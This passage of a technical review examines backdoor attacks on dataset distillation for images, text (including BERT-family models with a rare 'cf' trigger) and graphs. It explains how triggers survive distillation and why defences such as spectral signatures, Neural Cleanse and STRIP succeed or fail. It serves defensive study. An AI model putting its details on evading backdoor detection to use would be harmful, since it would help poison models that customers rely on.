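The set-ups differed, since Yang and colleagues' networks were 9 to 22 points more accurate on clean data than Liu and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are also close to the 53.9% in the standard comparison of distillation methods, while Liu and colleagues' are well below it. Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments therefore used a weaker version of gradient matching, a weaker network, or both.

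Image size may explain part of the gap on STL-10. Liu and colleagues shrank the pictures to 32×32 pixels, while Yang and colleagues kept the original 96×96. If both used a 2×2 trigger, it covered 0.39% of the smaller picture and 0.04% of the larger one. But image size can't be the whole explanation, because DOORPING reached 100% success on the larger STL-10 pictures with DataDAM, and its success on SVHN dropped between the two papers even though both used 32×32 pictures.

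NaiveAttack fell from 85% to 11.5% on SVHN even though the later experiment also used gradient matching. Retests had suggested that distribution matching loses a white square that gradient matching sometimes keeps, but the change of method can't explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues may have patched only pictures that already belonged to the target class, which would be a weaker attack, or the better distillation may have removed the square.

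The SVHN results also need some caution. Liu and colleagues (2023) write that the original method breaks down numerically on datasets as large as SVHN, yet their tables include SVHN results for that method. Most of the evidence that a small fixed trigger can survive distillation comes from SVHN, so an independent repeat with their code would be especially useful.

The Tiny-ImageNet results conflict in a different way. For DOORPING with IDM and the small convolutional network, *SNEAKDOOR* reports a success rate of 8.9% and *InkDrop* reports 100%. Both list 51.2% clean accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the numbers almost certainly come from the same experiment, and one success rate is probably a copying error. The 100% is slightly more suspect because the neighbouring results are also 100%, while the 8.9% has its own standard deviation of 1.3 points. Neither success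 rate can support a claim about IDM until the researchers resolve the discrepancy.

### Soft labels, trained models and image generators

The comparisons so far cover the original method, gradient matching and distribution matching. Many methods for larger datasets work differently, so poison can enter the distilled set in other ways. The following arguments are based on how those methods work, and experiments would have to confirm them.

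When SRe2L trains its own model on the raw data, that model is as likely to learn a backdoor from a contributor's white square as any model trained on the full dataset. A square in 1% of the pictures barely changes the activation statistics that the synthetic images have to match, so those images may not contain it. The backdoor would still exist in the model that produces the soft labels.

Whether the backdoor reaches the customer depends on what the synthetic images contain. A common way to train on soft labels is to minimise

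$$-\sum_c q_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

for each image $x$, where $q_c(x)$ is the probability that the labelling model gives to class $c$ and $p_c(x)$ is the one from the customer's network. This is lowest when the two networks agree exactly. The customer's network therefore learns to copy the labelling model's answers on these images, including the wrong ones.

Soft labels could preserve a trigger that hard labels would suppress. Suppose a synthetic image of a horse has a faint white square in the corner, and the attacker's target class is "aeroplane". The hard label "horse" trains the network to ignore the square. A backdoored labelling model might instead assign 70% "horse" and 30% "aeroplane", which trains the network to associate the square with aeroplanes. If no image has any trace of the square, the labels carry little information about how the labelling model would react to it, and the backdoor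 would probably be lost.

A distiller or an interceptor could also change the labels and leave the images untouched. With 50 images for each of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, a single set of soft labels contains 50 million probabilities, and some methods store many times more because they label many crops of each image. Someone who looked through the images would find nothing wrong, and a hash of the image files alone would still match. Soft labels therefore give both attackers another place to hide poison, though it is uncertain how well they could use it.

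Methods that start from a pretrained model or an image generator require the customer to trust another supplier. A generator trained on clean data might leave out a contributor's square, while one fine-tuned on the poisoned pictures might reproduce it as a normal part of an aeroplane. Methods that assemble images from crops of real photographs could copy a whole patched corner into the distilled set, without the averaging that dilutes triggers in distribution matching.

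### The choices compared

| Choice | Effect on attack success | Does it really lower the risk? | Attacker it applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image per class instead of ten | With gradient matching, tuned triggers fall to about chance; with the original method, no change | Little, because accuracy also falls sharply | Distiller | Strong for DOORPING |
| Ten images per class instead of fifty | Fixed square weaker on SVHN; tuned triggers slightly weaker or unchanged | Sometimes, but accuracy falls | Contributor and distiller | Weak for the fixed square, since a later SVHN test disagrees; moderate for tuned triggers |
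| IDM instead of DM | Lower for some triggers and datasets, higher for others | Sometimes, with no loss of accuracy | Mainly distiller | Moderate that the method matters; weak that either is safer |
| A different distilling network | AlexNetBN helps DOORPING and usually hurts relax-trigger | Sometimes, but not predictably | Contributor and distiller | Moderate |
| A different network for the customer | Often lower, but sometimes still 100% | Sometimes with the matching methods; with the original method, mainly lowers accuracy | Distiller | Moderate |
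| Shorter distillation | Generally lower at first | Mostly lowers accuracy | Contributor and distiller | Weak |
| Less raw data at the same poisoning rate | Usually lower | Unclear, because the number of triggered images also falls | Contributor and distiller | Weak |
| A lower poisoning rate | Usually lower | Yes, with little effect on accuracy | Contributor and distiller | Strong |
| A smaller trigger | Usually lower for fixed squares; little change for DOORPING | Yes for fixed squares, but the attacker chooses the size | Contributor and distiller | Moderate |
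| Hard labels instead of soft ones | Possibly lower | Possibly, by closing one route for poison | All three | Argument from how the methods work |

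## Tests of defences

No distillation setting reliably removes a backdoor, so a customer who distrusts a distilled set has to look for the backdoor, repair the model or screen the model's input images. Three groups of researchers have tried about fifteen existing defences on distilled sets and the models trained on them. Each group tested its own attack and concluded that the defences mostly fail. But their results include some clear successes, especially for defences that screen inputs, and several of the failures come from weak models or broken repairs.

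### Where a defence can act

| Where it acts | Who can use it | Attackers it could stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, or the distillation itself | An honest distiller | Contributor | Spectral signatures, changes to the distillation objective |
| Finished distilled set | The customer | All three | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, SCAn, activation clustering |
| Trained model | The customer | All three | Neural Cleanse, ABS, attention distillation, pruning |
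| Inputs at use | The customer | All three | STRIP, autoencoders |

Liu and colleagues tested nine defences against DOORPING, the four-pixel trigger that the distiller keeps adjusting. Chung and colleagues tested eight against simple-trigger (a white square of varying size) and relax-trigger (a faint pattern over the whole image). Yang and colleagues tested five against SneakDoor, which computes a separate faint pattern for each image. All three groups assumed a dishonest distiller, so they didn't test filters on the raw data.

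They also didn't run the defences on models trained on the full poisoned dataset. Without that control, we can't tell whether a defence failed because of distillation or because of the attack's design. SneakDoor, for instance, has no universal trigger, so it would probably evade a search for one in ordinary training too.

### Before and during distillation

An honest distiller can search the raw data for a contributor's poison while every poisoned picture is still a separate file. *Spectral signatures*, a standard filter, starts by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, the defender records the features $\phi(x_i)$ that the network computes for every image, takes their average $\bar\phi$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the features vary most. Each image then gets the score

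$$s_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains again on the rest.

In the earlier worked example, a contributor put a white square on 500 of the 5,450 images labelled "aeroplane". Suppose the direction of greatest variation measures the brightness of the square, from 0 to 1. The class average is 0.092, so a patched image scores $(1-0.092)^2\approx0.82$, about 100 times the clean image's score of $0.092^2\approx0.008$. Deleting the highest-scoring tenth of the class would remove all the patched images. Real features are noisier, but the filter can work because of this gap in scores.

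The filter doesn't depend on what happens to the data afterwards, so a distiller who uses it before compressing the data should find as much poison as someone preparing the same data for ordinary training. Distillation may then dilute whatever the filter missed. Neither step protects the customer if the distiller is dishonest.

A distiller can also change the distillation objective so that a few unusual images have less influence. Zheng and Li's version stopped targeted poison, but that poison had no trigger, so the method might not stop a backdoor.

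Yang and colleagues recommend building anomaly detection and certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, into the distillation process, but they don't develop or test either. A customer would also need a way to check that the distiller had used them.

There is little reason to expect that distilling a suspect set again would remove a backdoor with a tuned trigger, because the trigger has already survived one distillation. A customer who still has the original raw data could distil that instead, but would then not need the outside distiller.

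### Filtering the finished set

Spectral signatures has much less information to use after distillation. If the ten synthetic aeroplanes all had the same faint white square, every score in the example would be zero, so no image would stand out. The only way to delete the poison would be to delete the whole class.

Ten images are also too few for reliable statistics. ResNet-18 describes each image with 512 features, whose covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but ten images can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions. Any of them may look unusual in one of those directions just because there are so few others to compare it with.

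Liu and colleagues computed average spectral scores for images distilled with DOORPING and for clean ones. The poisoned images should have scored higher but did so in only five of 16 settings. SCAn, which tests whether the images of a class look like a mixture of two groups, also missed the target class every time. It flags a class whose statistic exceeds 7.39, and the highest statistic for the target class was 7.08, on Fashion-MNIST with gradient matching.

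SPECTRE refines spectral signatures with an estimate of normal variation that outliers can't easily distort. Liu and colleagues ran it with the target class known, on equal numbers of poisoned and clean synthetic images from that class. The table shows its accuracy in per cent; guessing would give 50%.

| Distillation method and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
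| Original method, AlexNet | 60 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Original method, small convolutional network | 90 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 60 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Gradient matching, small convolutional network | 50 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

SPECTRE separated the two kinds of image perfectly on SVHN with the original method. With gradient matching it averaged 55%, hardly better than guessing. The scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each is based on only ten or twenty images, so a score of 60% or 70% could easily be due to chance.

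The test was also easier than a customer's task, because a customer doesn't know the target class and doesn't receive a poisoned set with clean synthetic images mixed in. The perfect scores still show that poisoned images can differ measurably from clean ones, which could help someone who has a trusted distilled set of the same data for comparison.

Chung and colleagues tested filters more realistically by applying each defence and then measuring the resulting model, a residual network. The table gives relax-trigger's attack success rate in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The number after each dataset's name is the size of its distilled set.

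| Defence | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 500 | GTSRB, 430 | GTSRB, 2,150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 (26.3) | 90.9 (34.0) | 69.1 (37.5) | 65.3 (75.4) |
| Spectral signatures | 6.0 (21.1) | 29.0 (32.5) | 25.1 (13.4) | 26.0 (40.0) |
| Activation clustering | 44.6 (26.2) | 58.2 (33.2) | 28.3 (23.9) | 61.8 (65.8) |
| SCAn | 55.6 (27.2) | 82.6 (35.4) | 53.7 (36.9) | 70.5 (82.5) |
| STRIP, used to clean the data | 50.3 (25.1) | 83.4 (34.3) | 50.5 (30.9) | 63.8 (72.4) |
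| Anti-backdoor learning | 73.3 (14.0) | 13.4 (29.1) | 45.0 (32.3) | 65.9 (80.9) |
| Attention distillation | 21.7 (31.6) | 44.2 (37.8) | 67.2 (93.3) | 33.7 (94.3) |
| Fine-pruning | 33.5 (15.9) | 32.3 (20.8) | 53.5 (22.8) | 68.7 (55.8) |
| STRIP, used on inputs | 36.0 (23.8) | 40.1 (30.6) | 61.9 (33.9) | 45.4 (67.9) |

On the larger CIFAR-10 set, filtering with spectral signatures cut relax-trigger's attack success from 91% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Chung and colleagues' conclusion that relax-trigger evades all eight defences is therefore too strong for that set. On the traffic signs, the filter also cut attack success by more than half, but clean accuracy fell from 75% to 40% on the larger set and from 37% to 13% on the smaller one.

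It isn't clear how much of this comes from the filters finding the right images. Chung and colleagues don't report how many images each filter deleted, and losing even three of a class's ten images could weaken both the backdoor and performance on the real task. Deleting the same number at random would show how much of the effect comes from simply having fewer images.

Many of the networks were also too weak for a fair test. Those trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images had a clean accuracy of only 23% to 29% before any defence, and the smaller white squares hardly worked as triggers, so there was little backdoor to remove. The network trained on 2,150 traffic-sign images was good enough that someone might use it. There, only spectral signatures, attention distillation and STRIP applied to inputs reduced relax-trigger's success by more than a few percentage points.

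Filters worked better against a visible square when the attack had created a backdoor. With 430 traffic-sign images, a backdoor triggered by an 8×8 white square succeeded 47.5% of the time. Cleaning the data with STRIP lowered that to 8.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 38.9% to 35.0%.

### Looking through the images

Looking through a hundred images would catch a crude attack on the finished set, such as a white square on one image. Visual inspection is less useful when the poison entered before distillation, because the customer has no natural picture to compare with a synthetic one. A clean synthetic image of a ship may contain many odd patches of colour that would be suspicious in a photograph.

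Researchers disagree about how visible the older triggers are in distilled images. Liu and colleagues judged DOORPING's trigger completely hidden, and Chung and colleagues expect that people can hardly detect a trigger in images with no clear link to the originals. In *InkDrop*, however, Yang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks leave unnatural patterns that give the trigger away, and show examples.

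All of these researchers knew which images had been poisoned. A proper test would give inspectors a mixture of clean and poisoned sets and count how often they correctly identified the poisoned ones. Inspection also takes too long for larger datasets. At one second per image, a distilled set of 50,000 images would take nearly 14 hours.

### Searching the model for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* examines the trained model instead of the data. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images of other classes to it. A backdoored class should need an unusually small patch, because the model already has a shortcut to it. If $m_c$ is the patch size for class $c$, its anomaly index is

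$$\frac{|m_c-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{median distance from the median}},$$

and an index above 2 for an unusually small patch counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose the target class needs a patch of 5 pixels and the other nine classes need 50, 54, 56, 59, 61, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 60 and the median distance from it is 6, so the target class has an index of about 6.2, well above the threshold. In a less robust model, small patches might be enough for every class. If the other nine sizes were 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18 and 20, the target class would have an index of only 1.2 with the same 5-pixel patch.

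This could be why the method works poorly on distilled sets, since models trained on them are often inaccurate and may be easy to push into predicting any class. In Liu and colleagues' tests, every DOORPING model had an index below 2. They don't report the patch sizes or the indices of clean distilled models, which would show whether this explanation is right.

SneakDoor's highest Neural Cleanse index was 1.91, just below the detection threshold, on Tiny-ImageNet with DataDAM. This result is weak evidence about distillation because Neural Cleanse searches for a universal trigger, which SneakDoor lacks. Yang and colleagues also tried PIXEL, a later method that reconstructs triggers in a similar way, and its scores stayed below the threshold too.

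ABS stimulates one neuron inside the network at a time and checks whether this pushes the output towards the same class regardless of the input. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger for each suspicious neuron. Liu and colleagues found no suspicious neurons in any DOORPING model. For SneakDoor, the reconstructed triggers worked between 14% and 57% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe all these rates as low, but 57% is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean distilled model.

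### Repairing the model

*Neural attention distillation* is meant to remove a backdoor without first finding the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the suspect network on a small set of clean images to bring its attention maps closer to those of a trusted network. Neurons that respond only to the trigger should then lose their influence.

When Liu and colleagues used this defence on DOORPING, each of the 16 repaired models put every image into a single class. In 14 models this was the target class, so the attack success rate was 100%. In the other two it was a different class, so the rate was 0%. Clean accuracy was 10% on the three balanced datasets and 6.7% on SVHN, which is the share of zeros among SVHN's test digits.

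Liu and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence, which is right in that the models were unusable. But these networks give the same answer with or without a trigger, so the result isn't evidence that the backdoor resisted the repair. The fine-tuning may have broken down. If a network's outputs become undefined numbers, common software returns class 0, which was also the target class.

Chung and colleagues found that the method can work on models trained on distilled data. On a set of 430 distilled traffic-sign images, it cut the success rate of an attack using a 16×16 white square as the trigger from 84.2% to 0.1% and raised clean accuracy from 38% to 94%. On the same set, it raised clean accuracy to 93% against the relax-trigger attack, but the attack still succeeded 67% of the time.

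The jump in clean accuracy must come mostly from the clean images used for the repair, since the distilled set alone gave 38%. A customer with enough clean data to reach 94% doesn't need the distilled set. The same is true of Liu and colleagues' set-up, which used 5% of the clean dataset and a trusted network trained on clean data. For CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, 25 times as many as the distilled set contained.

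Yang and colleagues tested two newer defences on SneakDoor. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) makes the network unlearn the normal task on a few clean images, lets it recover, and removes the neurons that this process links to the backdoor. Proactive defensive backdoor (PDB) plants a second, harmless backdoor during training, meant to overpower the attacker's. The defender adds a secret trigger to every input, which should make the model output a shifted label, and then shifts the label back.

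The table gives SneakDoor's attack success rate in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and distillation method | No defence | RNP | PDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DM | 98.9 (62.6) | 54.9 (23.3) | 13.8 (13.9) |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 99.6 (53.7) | 13.4 (38.7) | 0 (10.0) |
| CIFAR-10, DataDAM | 97.9 (59.1) | 98.5 (57.5) | 3.0 (6.6) |
| CIFAR-10, IDM | 97.5 (64.3) | 28.7 (44.2) | 41.9 (31.9) |
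| STL-10, DM | 97.3 (59.8) | 6.3 (27.9) | 4.3 (47.2) |
| STL-10, gradient matching | 99.8 (56.5) | 89.6 (39.6) | 1.0 (11.5) |
| STL-10, DataDAM | 99.2 (53.2) | 84.9 (49.6) | 3.1 (12.9) |
| STL-10, IDM | 97.9 (65.8) | 58.9 (48.9) | 0.4 (26.5) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DM | 100 (50.3) | 6.0 (27.0) | 0 (10.3) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, gradient matching | 100 (43.2) | 2.0 (24.5) | 0 (5.7) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DataDAM | 100 (48.2) | 76.0 (33.2) | 0 (5.4) |
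| Tiny-ImageNet, IDM | 100 (51.7) | 92.0 (34.5) | 16.0 (8.0) |

These models were reasonably accurate before the defence, so their drops in accuracy are more informative than those in the tests on small CIFAR-10 sets. On CIFAR-10 with DM, RNP lowered clean accuracy by 39 points, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. RNP did better with gradient matching, reducing the attack success rate to 13% while lowering clean accuracy by 15 points.

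PDB lowered attack success to 16% or less in 11 of the 12 settings, but usually by ruining the model's clean accuracy. Its best result was on STL-10 with DM, where attack success fell from 97.3% to 4.3% and clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.2%. In Yang and colleagues' other tests, a poisoned set of 20 images per class gave 48.8% clean accuracy on the same task. PDB therefore reduced accuracy about as much as removing three fifths of the distilled set.

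PDB's result on CIFAR-10 with DataDAM suggests why the method fits distilled data badly. Clean accuracy was 6.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. This could happen if the network never learned the defender's backdoor, because shifting the labels back would then make its correct answers wrong. A few hundred synthetic images may be too few for the network to learn a backdoor that an attacker or defender adds afterwards in the ordinary way.

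Some of SneakDoor's patterns would probably fool even a clean model, so part of the 54.9% success that remained after RNP may not be due to the backdoor.

Chung and colleagues also tried two repairs, with erratic results. *Anti-backdoor learning* assumes that a network learns poisoned examples unusually fast, so it sets aside the examples learned first and then trains the network to forget them. It cut relax-trigger's success from 91% to 13% with 500 CIFAR-10 images but raised it from 42% to 73% with 100. *Fine-pruning* removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. It lowered clean accuracy by about ten points or more on all four sets and didn't reduce the attack's success on the larger set of traffic signs.

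### Screening inputs

STRIP leaves the data and the model alone and checks each picture before accepting the model's answer. The defender blends the incoming picture $x$ with several clean images $z_1,\dots,z_n$, runs the model on every blend, and averages the entropy of the answers, a measure of how uncertain they are:

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_c p_c(x\oplus z_j)\,\log p_c(x\oplus z_j).$$

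Here $x\oplus z_j$ is a blend and $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. A clean picture of a frog blended in turn with a truck, a horse and a ship should produce varied and uncertain answers. If the picture contains a trigger strong enough to override everything else, the model will confidently predict the target class each time. The defender therefore rejects pictures whose entropy is below a threshold, chosen so that few clean pictures fall under it.

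The size of the distilled set hardly matters for this method. The method needs a few clean images, which most customers could find or photograph themselves, and extra computation for every input.

Liu and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 pictures with DOORPING's trigger and 2,000 clean ones, blending each with ten others. STRIP missed at most 2.4% of the triggered pictures in 13 of 16 settings and 11% in another, and it never rejected more than 2.3% of the clean ones. This is the best result for any defence in the three series.

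In the remaining two settings, both on Fashion-MNIST with gradient matching, the filter accepted every picture, triggered or clean. A badly placed threshold would produce this result. Liu and colleagues calculate the threshold from the distribution of clean entropies, and if those vary widely, a formula that assumes a bell curve can put it below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so the filter would never reject anything. If this happened, a simple change to the threshold might fix the problem.

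The attacker can respond by using a weaker trigger. Liu and colleagues tried DOORPING triggers from earlier rounds of distillation, and one evaded STRIP 59.5% of the time and had an attack success rate of 76.7%. They call this a decent attack that can evade STRIP in practice.

To succeed, though, an attack must use a picture that both passes the filter and fools the model. If both rates apply to the same set of test pictures, between 36% and 59.5% of them did both. This is a serious weakness, but without a filter DOORPING usually succeeds almost every time. The attacker also has to know or guess that the customer uses STRIP.

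Chung and colleagues found STRIP much less useful against relax-trigger. STRIP lowered clean accuracy by about a tenth in nearly every test, such as from 75.4% to 67.9% on the larger traffic-sign dataset. They probably set the filter to reject 10% of clean pictures and counted each rejection as an error. If so, the loss came from a setting that a customer could change rather than from damage caused by the defence.

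On the smaller set of signs, relax-trigger's success also fell by about a tenth, from 69.1% to 61.9%, so STRIP was rejecting successful triggered pictures no more often than clean ones. STRIP did better with 500 CIFAR-10 images, where the attack's success fell from 91% to 40%. Blending may obscure a faint pattern that covers the whole picture more easily than a strong trigger in one corner, and the model's answers would then vary as they do for a clean picture.

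STRIP cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0% when the trigger was an opaque white square covering the whole image, while clean accuracy fell from 29.0% to 26.0%. This was an easy test, because the filter only had to reject one blank image.

Another defence cleans every input instead of rejecting suspicious ones. A *de-noising autoencoder* is a network that learns to remove random noise from pictures. Passing each picture through it before classification may also remove a four-pixel trigger. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for DOORPING with gradient matching, with clean accuracy in brackets.

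| Dataset and network | No defence | De-noising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 100 (75.1) | 0 (67.9) |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 100 (73.4) | 0.1 (65.3) |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 100 (36.4) | 1.3 (34.4) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 100 (30.8) | 0 (28.7) |
| STL-10, AlexNet | 81.1 (31.7) | 0 (29.7) |
| STL-10, small convolutional network | 98.1 (33.1) | 0 (26.2) |
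| SVHN, AlexNet | 69.3 (41.9) | 2.8 (26.1) |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 100 (20.3) | 85.7 (15.3) |

The de-noising autoencoder stopped the attack in seven of the eight settings, and in three of them it lowered clean accuracy by only about 2 points. Liu and colleagues nevertheless reject it because of the lost accuracy. Their example is a fall to 19.1% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the original method, but that figure matches their results for a different autoencoder. The de-noising autoencoder lowered accuracy in that setting from 63.5% to 26.4%, which is still a severe loss. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how the distiller made the set.

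The zeros in the table should be read with some caution. Liu and colleagues write that they add the trigger to the whole test set, so a working model should score above zero. They may have left the target class out of this test, or the autoencoder may have made that class unrecognisable.

They also tried the de-noising autoencoder on NaiveAttack, whose trigger is a fixed white square that a contributor could plant. On SVHN with AlexNet and gradient matching, the autoencoder cut attack success from 33% to 0% without lowering clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and the original distillation method, it cut attack success from 69% to 10%, the level expected by chance, but clean accuracy fell from 65% to 28%.

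The other design, a *de-trigger autoencoder*, learns to turn triggered pictures back into clean ones, so the defender has to know the trigger in advance. It still usually lowered accuracy more than the de-noising version did. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and gradient matching, it left attack success at 28% and clean accuracy at 20%.

Yang and colleagues tested five defences against SneakDoor. None of them screens or cleans inputs, although they classify ABS as a defence that does. SneakDoor's patterns are faint and spread over the picture, so STRIP might miss them, as it often missed relax-trigger. A denoising autoencoder might work better because it learns to remove small disturbances from the whole picture, but it would have to preserve the detail that the model needs.

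## Evidence from text, graphs and federated learning

A distiller can also plant backdoors in distilled text and graphs, with success rates above 90% in the main tests. Neither of the studies behind those results trained a model on the full poisoned data for comparison, so it is still unclear whether distillation protects against a contributor who poisons the original data. The closest evidence comes from a study of simpler ways to shrink a graph, some of which weakened backdoors much more than others.

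### How text is distilled

An algorithm can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel's brightness, so text methods take one of two approaches. Some replace each word with its *embedding*, the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent it, and adjust those numbers. The resulting sequences match no real words and work only with one model. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) notes that embeddings made with BERT, a widely used text model, can't train its close relative RoBERTa. Swapping each embedding for the nearest real word produces incoherent text with little training value. Other methods adjust a language model that writes the synthetic examples, so the customer receives readable sentences.

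*Backdoor Attack Against Dataset Distillation in Natural Language Processing* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) attacks one method of each kind. DwAL, which is based on the original distillation method, produces embeddings and labels that guide which parts of the input the model attends to. DiLM trains the language model GPT-2 by gradient matching and keeps a representative sample of the sentences it generates.

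The attacker is the distiller, who inserts a rare string such as "cf" into 20% of the training texts and relabels those texts as the target class. The distiller also replaces the string's embedding with the average embedding of words typical of that class, then runs an ordinary distillation. The table gives the results for BERT as percentages.

| Task and method | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned set | Clean accuracy, poisoned set | Attack success, unpoisoned set | Attack success, poisoned set |
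|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews), DwAL | 90.7 | 90.6 | 27.3 | 100 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), DwAL | 75.7 | 74.4 | 45.3 | 99.7 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI), DwAL | 85.9 | 85.0 | 41.5 | 100 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC), DwAL | 68.4 | 68.4 | 37.9 | 100 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), DiLM | 77.1 | 74.9 | 31.8 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC), DiLM | 68.4 | 67.6 | 37.5 | 91.6 |

Two other models, XLNet and RoBERTa, gave similar results. The scores for unpoisoned sets look high because chance is about 25% on AGNews, which has four classes, and about 50% on the other tasks, which have two.

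DwAL used one synthetic example per class, so two examples were enough to encode both the film-review task and the backdoor. In the image tests of the original distillation method, a tuned trigger also remained effective with one image per class.

These results are consistent with the finding that a small white square often fails as a trigger when added to 1% of the raw images. The lowest poisoning rate in the text study was higher, at 5% (about 3,350 film reviews), and at that rate the attack on BERT with DwAL succeeded 78% of the time. The attack also replaces the string's embedding, so the string is more than a fixed trigger.

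### Doubts about the text results

It isn't clear how the replaced embedding reaches the customer. The customer's copy of BERT has its own embedding for "cf", which a distiller who only delivers data can't change. If the experimenters used the replaced embedding at test time, the attack needs more access than they assume.

The published examples of DiLM's synthetic film reviews contain no trigger string, and Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that human inspection wouldn't detect the trigger. But a model is unlikely to learn to react to the trigger "cf" from 40 sentences that never contain it. If some of them do contain it, a customer could find it by looking for odd words. Counting the synthetic sentences that contain "cf" would show whether this is possible.

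The paraphrase results are also weak evidence on whether the attack preserves accuracy. In the task's standard development set, 68.4% of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score the same as the clean model.

### Defences for distilled text

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested five defences on BERT and XLNet. Three work on the input text. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less natural, and SCPD rewrites each sentence to fit a set grammatical pattern. RAP adds a small disturbance to the input and flags inputs whose prediction barely changes, since a strong trigger should keep the prediction the same.

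| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ONION | 85–94% | 1.3–4.3 points |
| SCPD | 79–89% | 1.4–6.8 points |
| RAP | 77–89% | 0.2–5.7 points |

ONION's failure is surprising, because a stray "cf" in a film review is the kind of word it should delete. Either ONION missed "cf" in most sentences or the attack worked without the string. Running ONION on a model trained on the full poisoned data would show whether distillation contributed to the failure.

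The other two results are harder to trust. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with an unusually small trigger, gave anomaly indices between 0.8 and 1.9, below its threshold of 2. But the standard index can't detect anything when there are only two classes. If their trigger sizes are $a$ and $b$, both lie $|a-b|/2$ from the median, so the index is always

$$\frac{|a-b|/2}{1.4826\times|a-b|/2}\approx0.67.$$

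The reported values differ from 0.67, so the experimenters must have calculated something else.

After neural attention distillation, the repair that fine-tunes a model on clean data, every model reportedly put all inputs into one class. Reported clean accuracy was 14% to 17% on film reviews and 8% to 9% on paraphrases. A model that always gives the same answer would get about half of the film reviews and at least 30% of the paraphrases right, so such models couldn't have had the reported accuracies.

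### Larger language models

More recent methods distil text for much larger models. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* describes a method that generates readable text with billion-parameter models. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) also generates readable text, using gradient matching. *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching* (2025) distils instruction-tuning data, which teach a model to follow requests, and reports gains of up to 2.7% over selecting real examples.

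Nobody appears to have published a backdoor test on distilled text for models of this size. The BERT attack may not carry over, because it depends on changing labels and most of the text that language models learn from has none. The label-free gradient matching in the 2026 paper is meant for distilling this unlabelled text.

### Backdoors in condensed graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. *Graph condensation* replaces a large graph with a small synthetic one for training such networks. GCond, a gradient-matching method, reduced 153,932 training nodes from Reddit to 154 and kept 95.3% of the original accuracy.

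In *Backdoor Graph Condensation*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed BGC, an attack that a dishonest provider of condensed graphs could carry out. The provider picks nodes that are typical of their class, relabels them as the target class and links each to a trigger, a group of four artificial nodes. A generator produces a different trigger for each node. Like DOORPING, BGC keeps updating its triggers during condensation, so they continue to work as the synthetic graph changes.

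BGC needs little poison on large graphs. By default it alters 80 of 44,625 training nodes on Flickr (0.18%) and 180 on Reddit (0.12%), compared with 10% on the small citation graphs Cora and Citeseer. Wu and colleagues tested four condensation methods at three sizes on each graph, but one method ran out of memory on Reddit. Across the remaining 45 settings, attack success was between 95.5% and 100%, and clean accuracy was at most about 1.5 points lower than with an unpoisoned condensed graph. These results closely match the image results for dishonest distillers.

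They also adapted two older attacks, GTA and DOORPING. GTA, an ordinary graph backdoor, is the nearest counterpart to a contributor's attack because it poisons the graph before condensation and isn't adjusted to the condensation process. Both attacks worked in some settings and failed in others. On one condensed version of Citeseer, GTA lowered clean accuracy from 73.8% to 69.0% and DOORPING lowered it to 55.5%. A trigger that isn't adjusted to condensation is therefore less reliable, as with images, but Wu and colleagues didn't run any of the attacks on the full graph.

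Networks trained on clean condensed graphs assigned at most 18% of the triggered nodes to the target class, which suggests that the triggers don't work without the poison. However, these scores are close to one divided by the number of classes the paper lists for each dataset, including 2.5% for Flickr (40 classes) and 0.5% for Reddit (210). The standard versions of these datasets have 7 and 41 classes, so there is no reason for measured scores to follow the listed numbers, and someone should repeat the control. The published tests of SneakDoor and InkDrop lack a control of this kind.

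BGC's success rate of at least 95% against a multilayer perceptron also doesn't fit the description of the attack. BGC adds its trigger as new neighbours of a node, but a multilayer perceptron ignores neighbours and uses only the node's own features. Either the attack also changes those features or the test contains an error.

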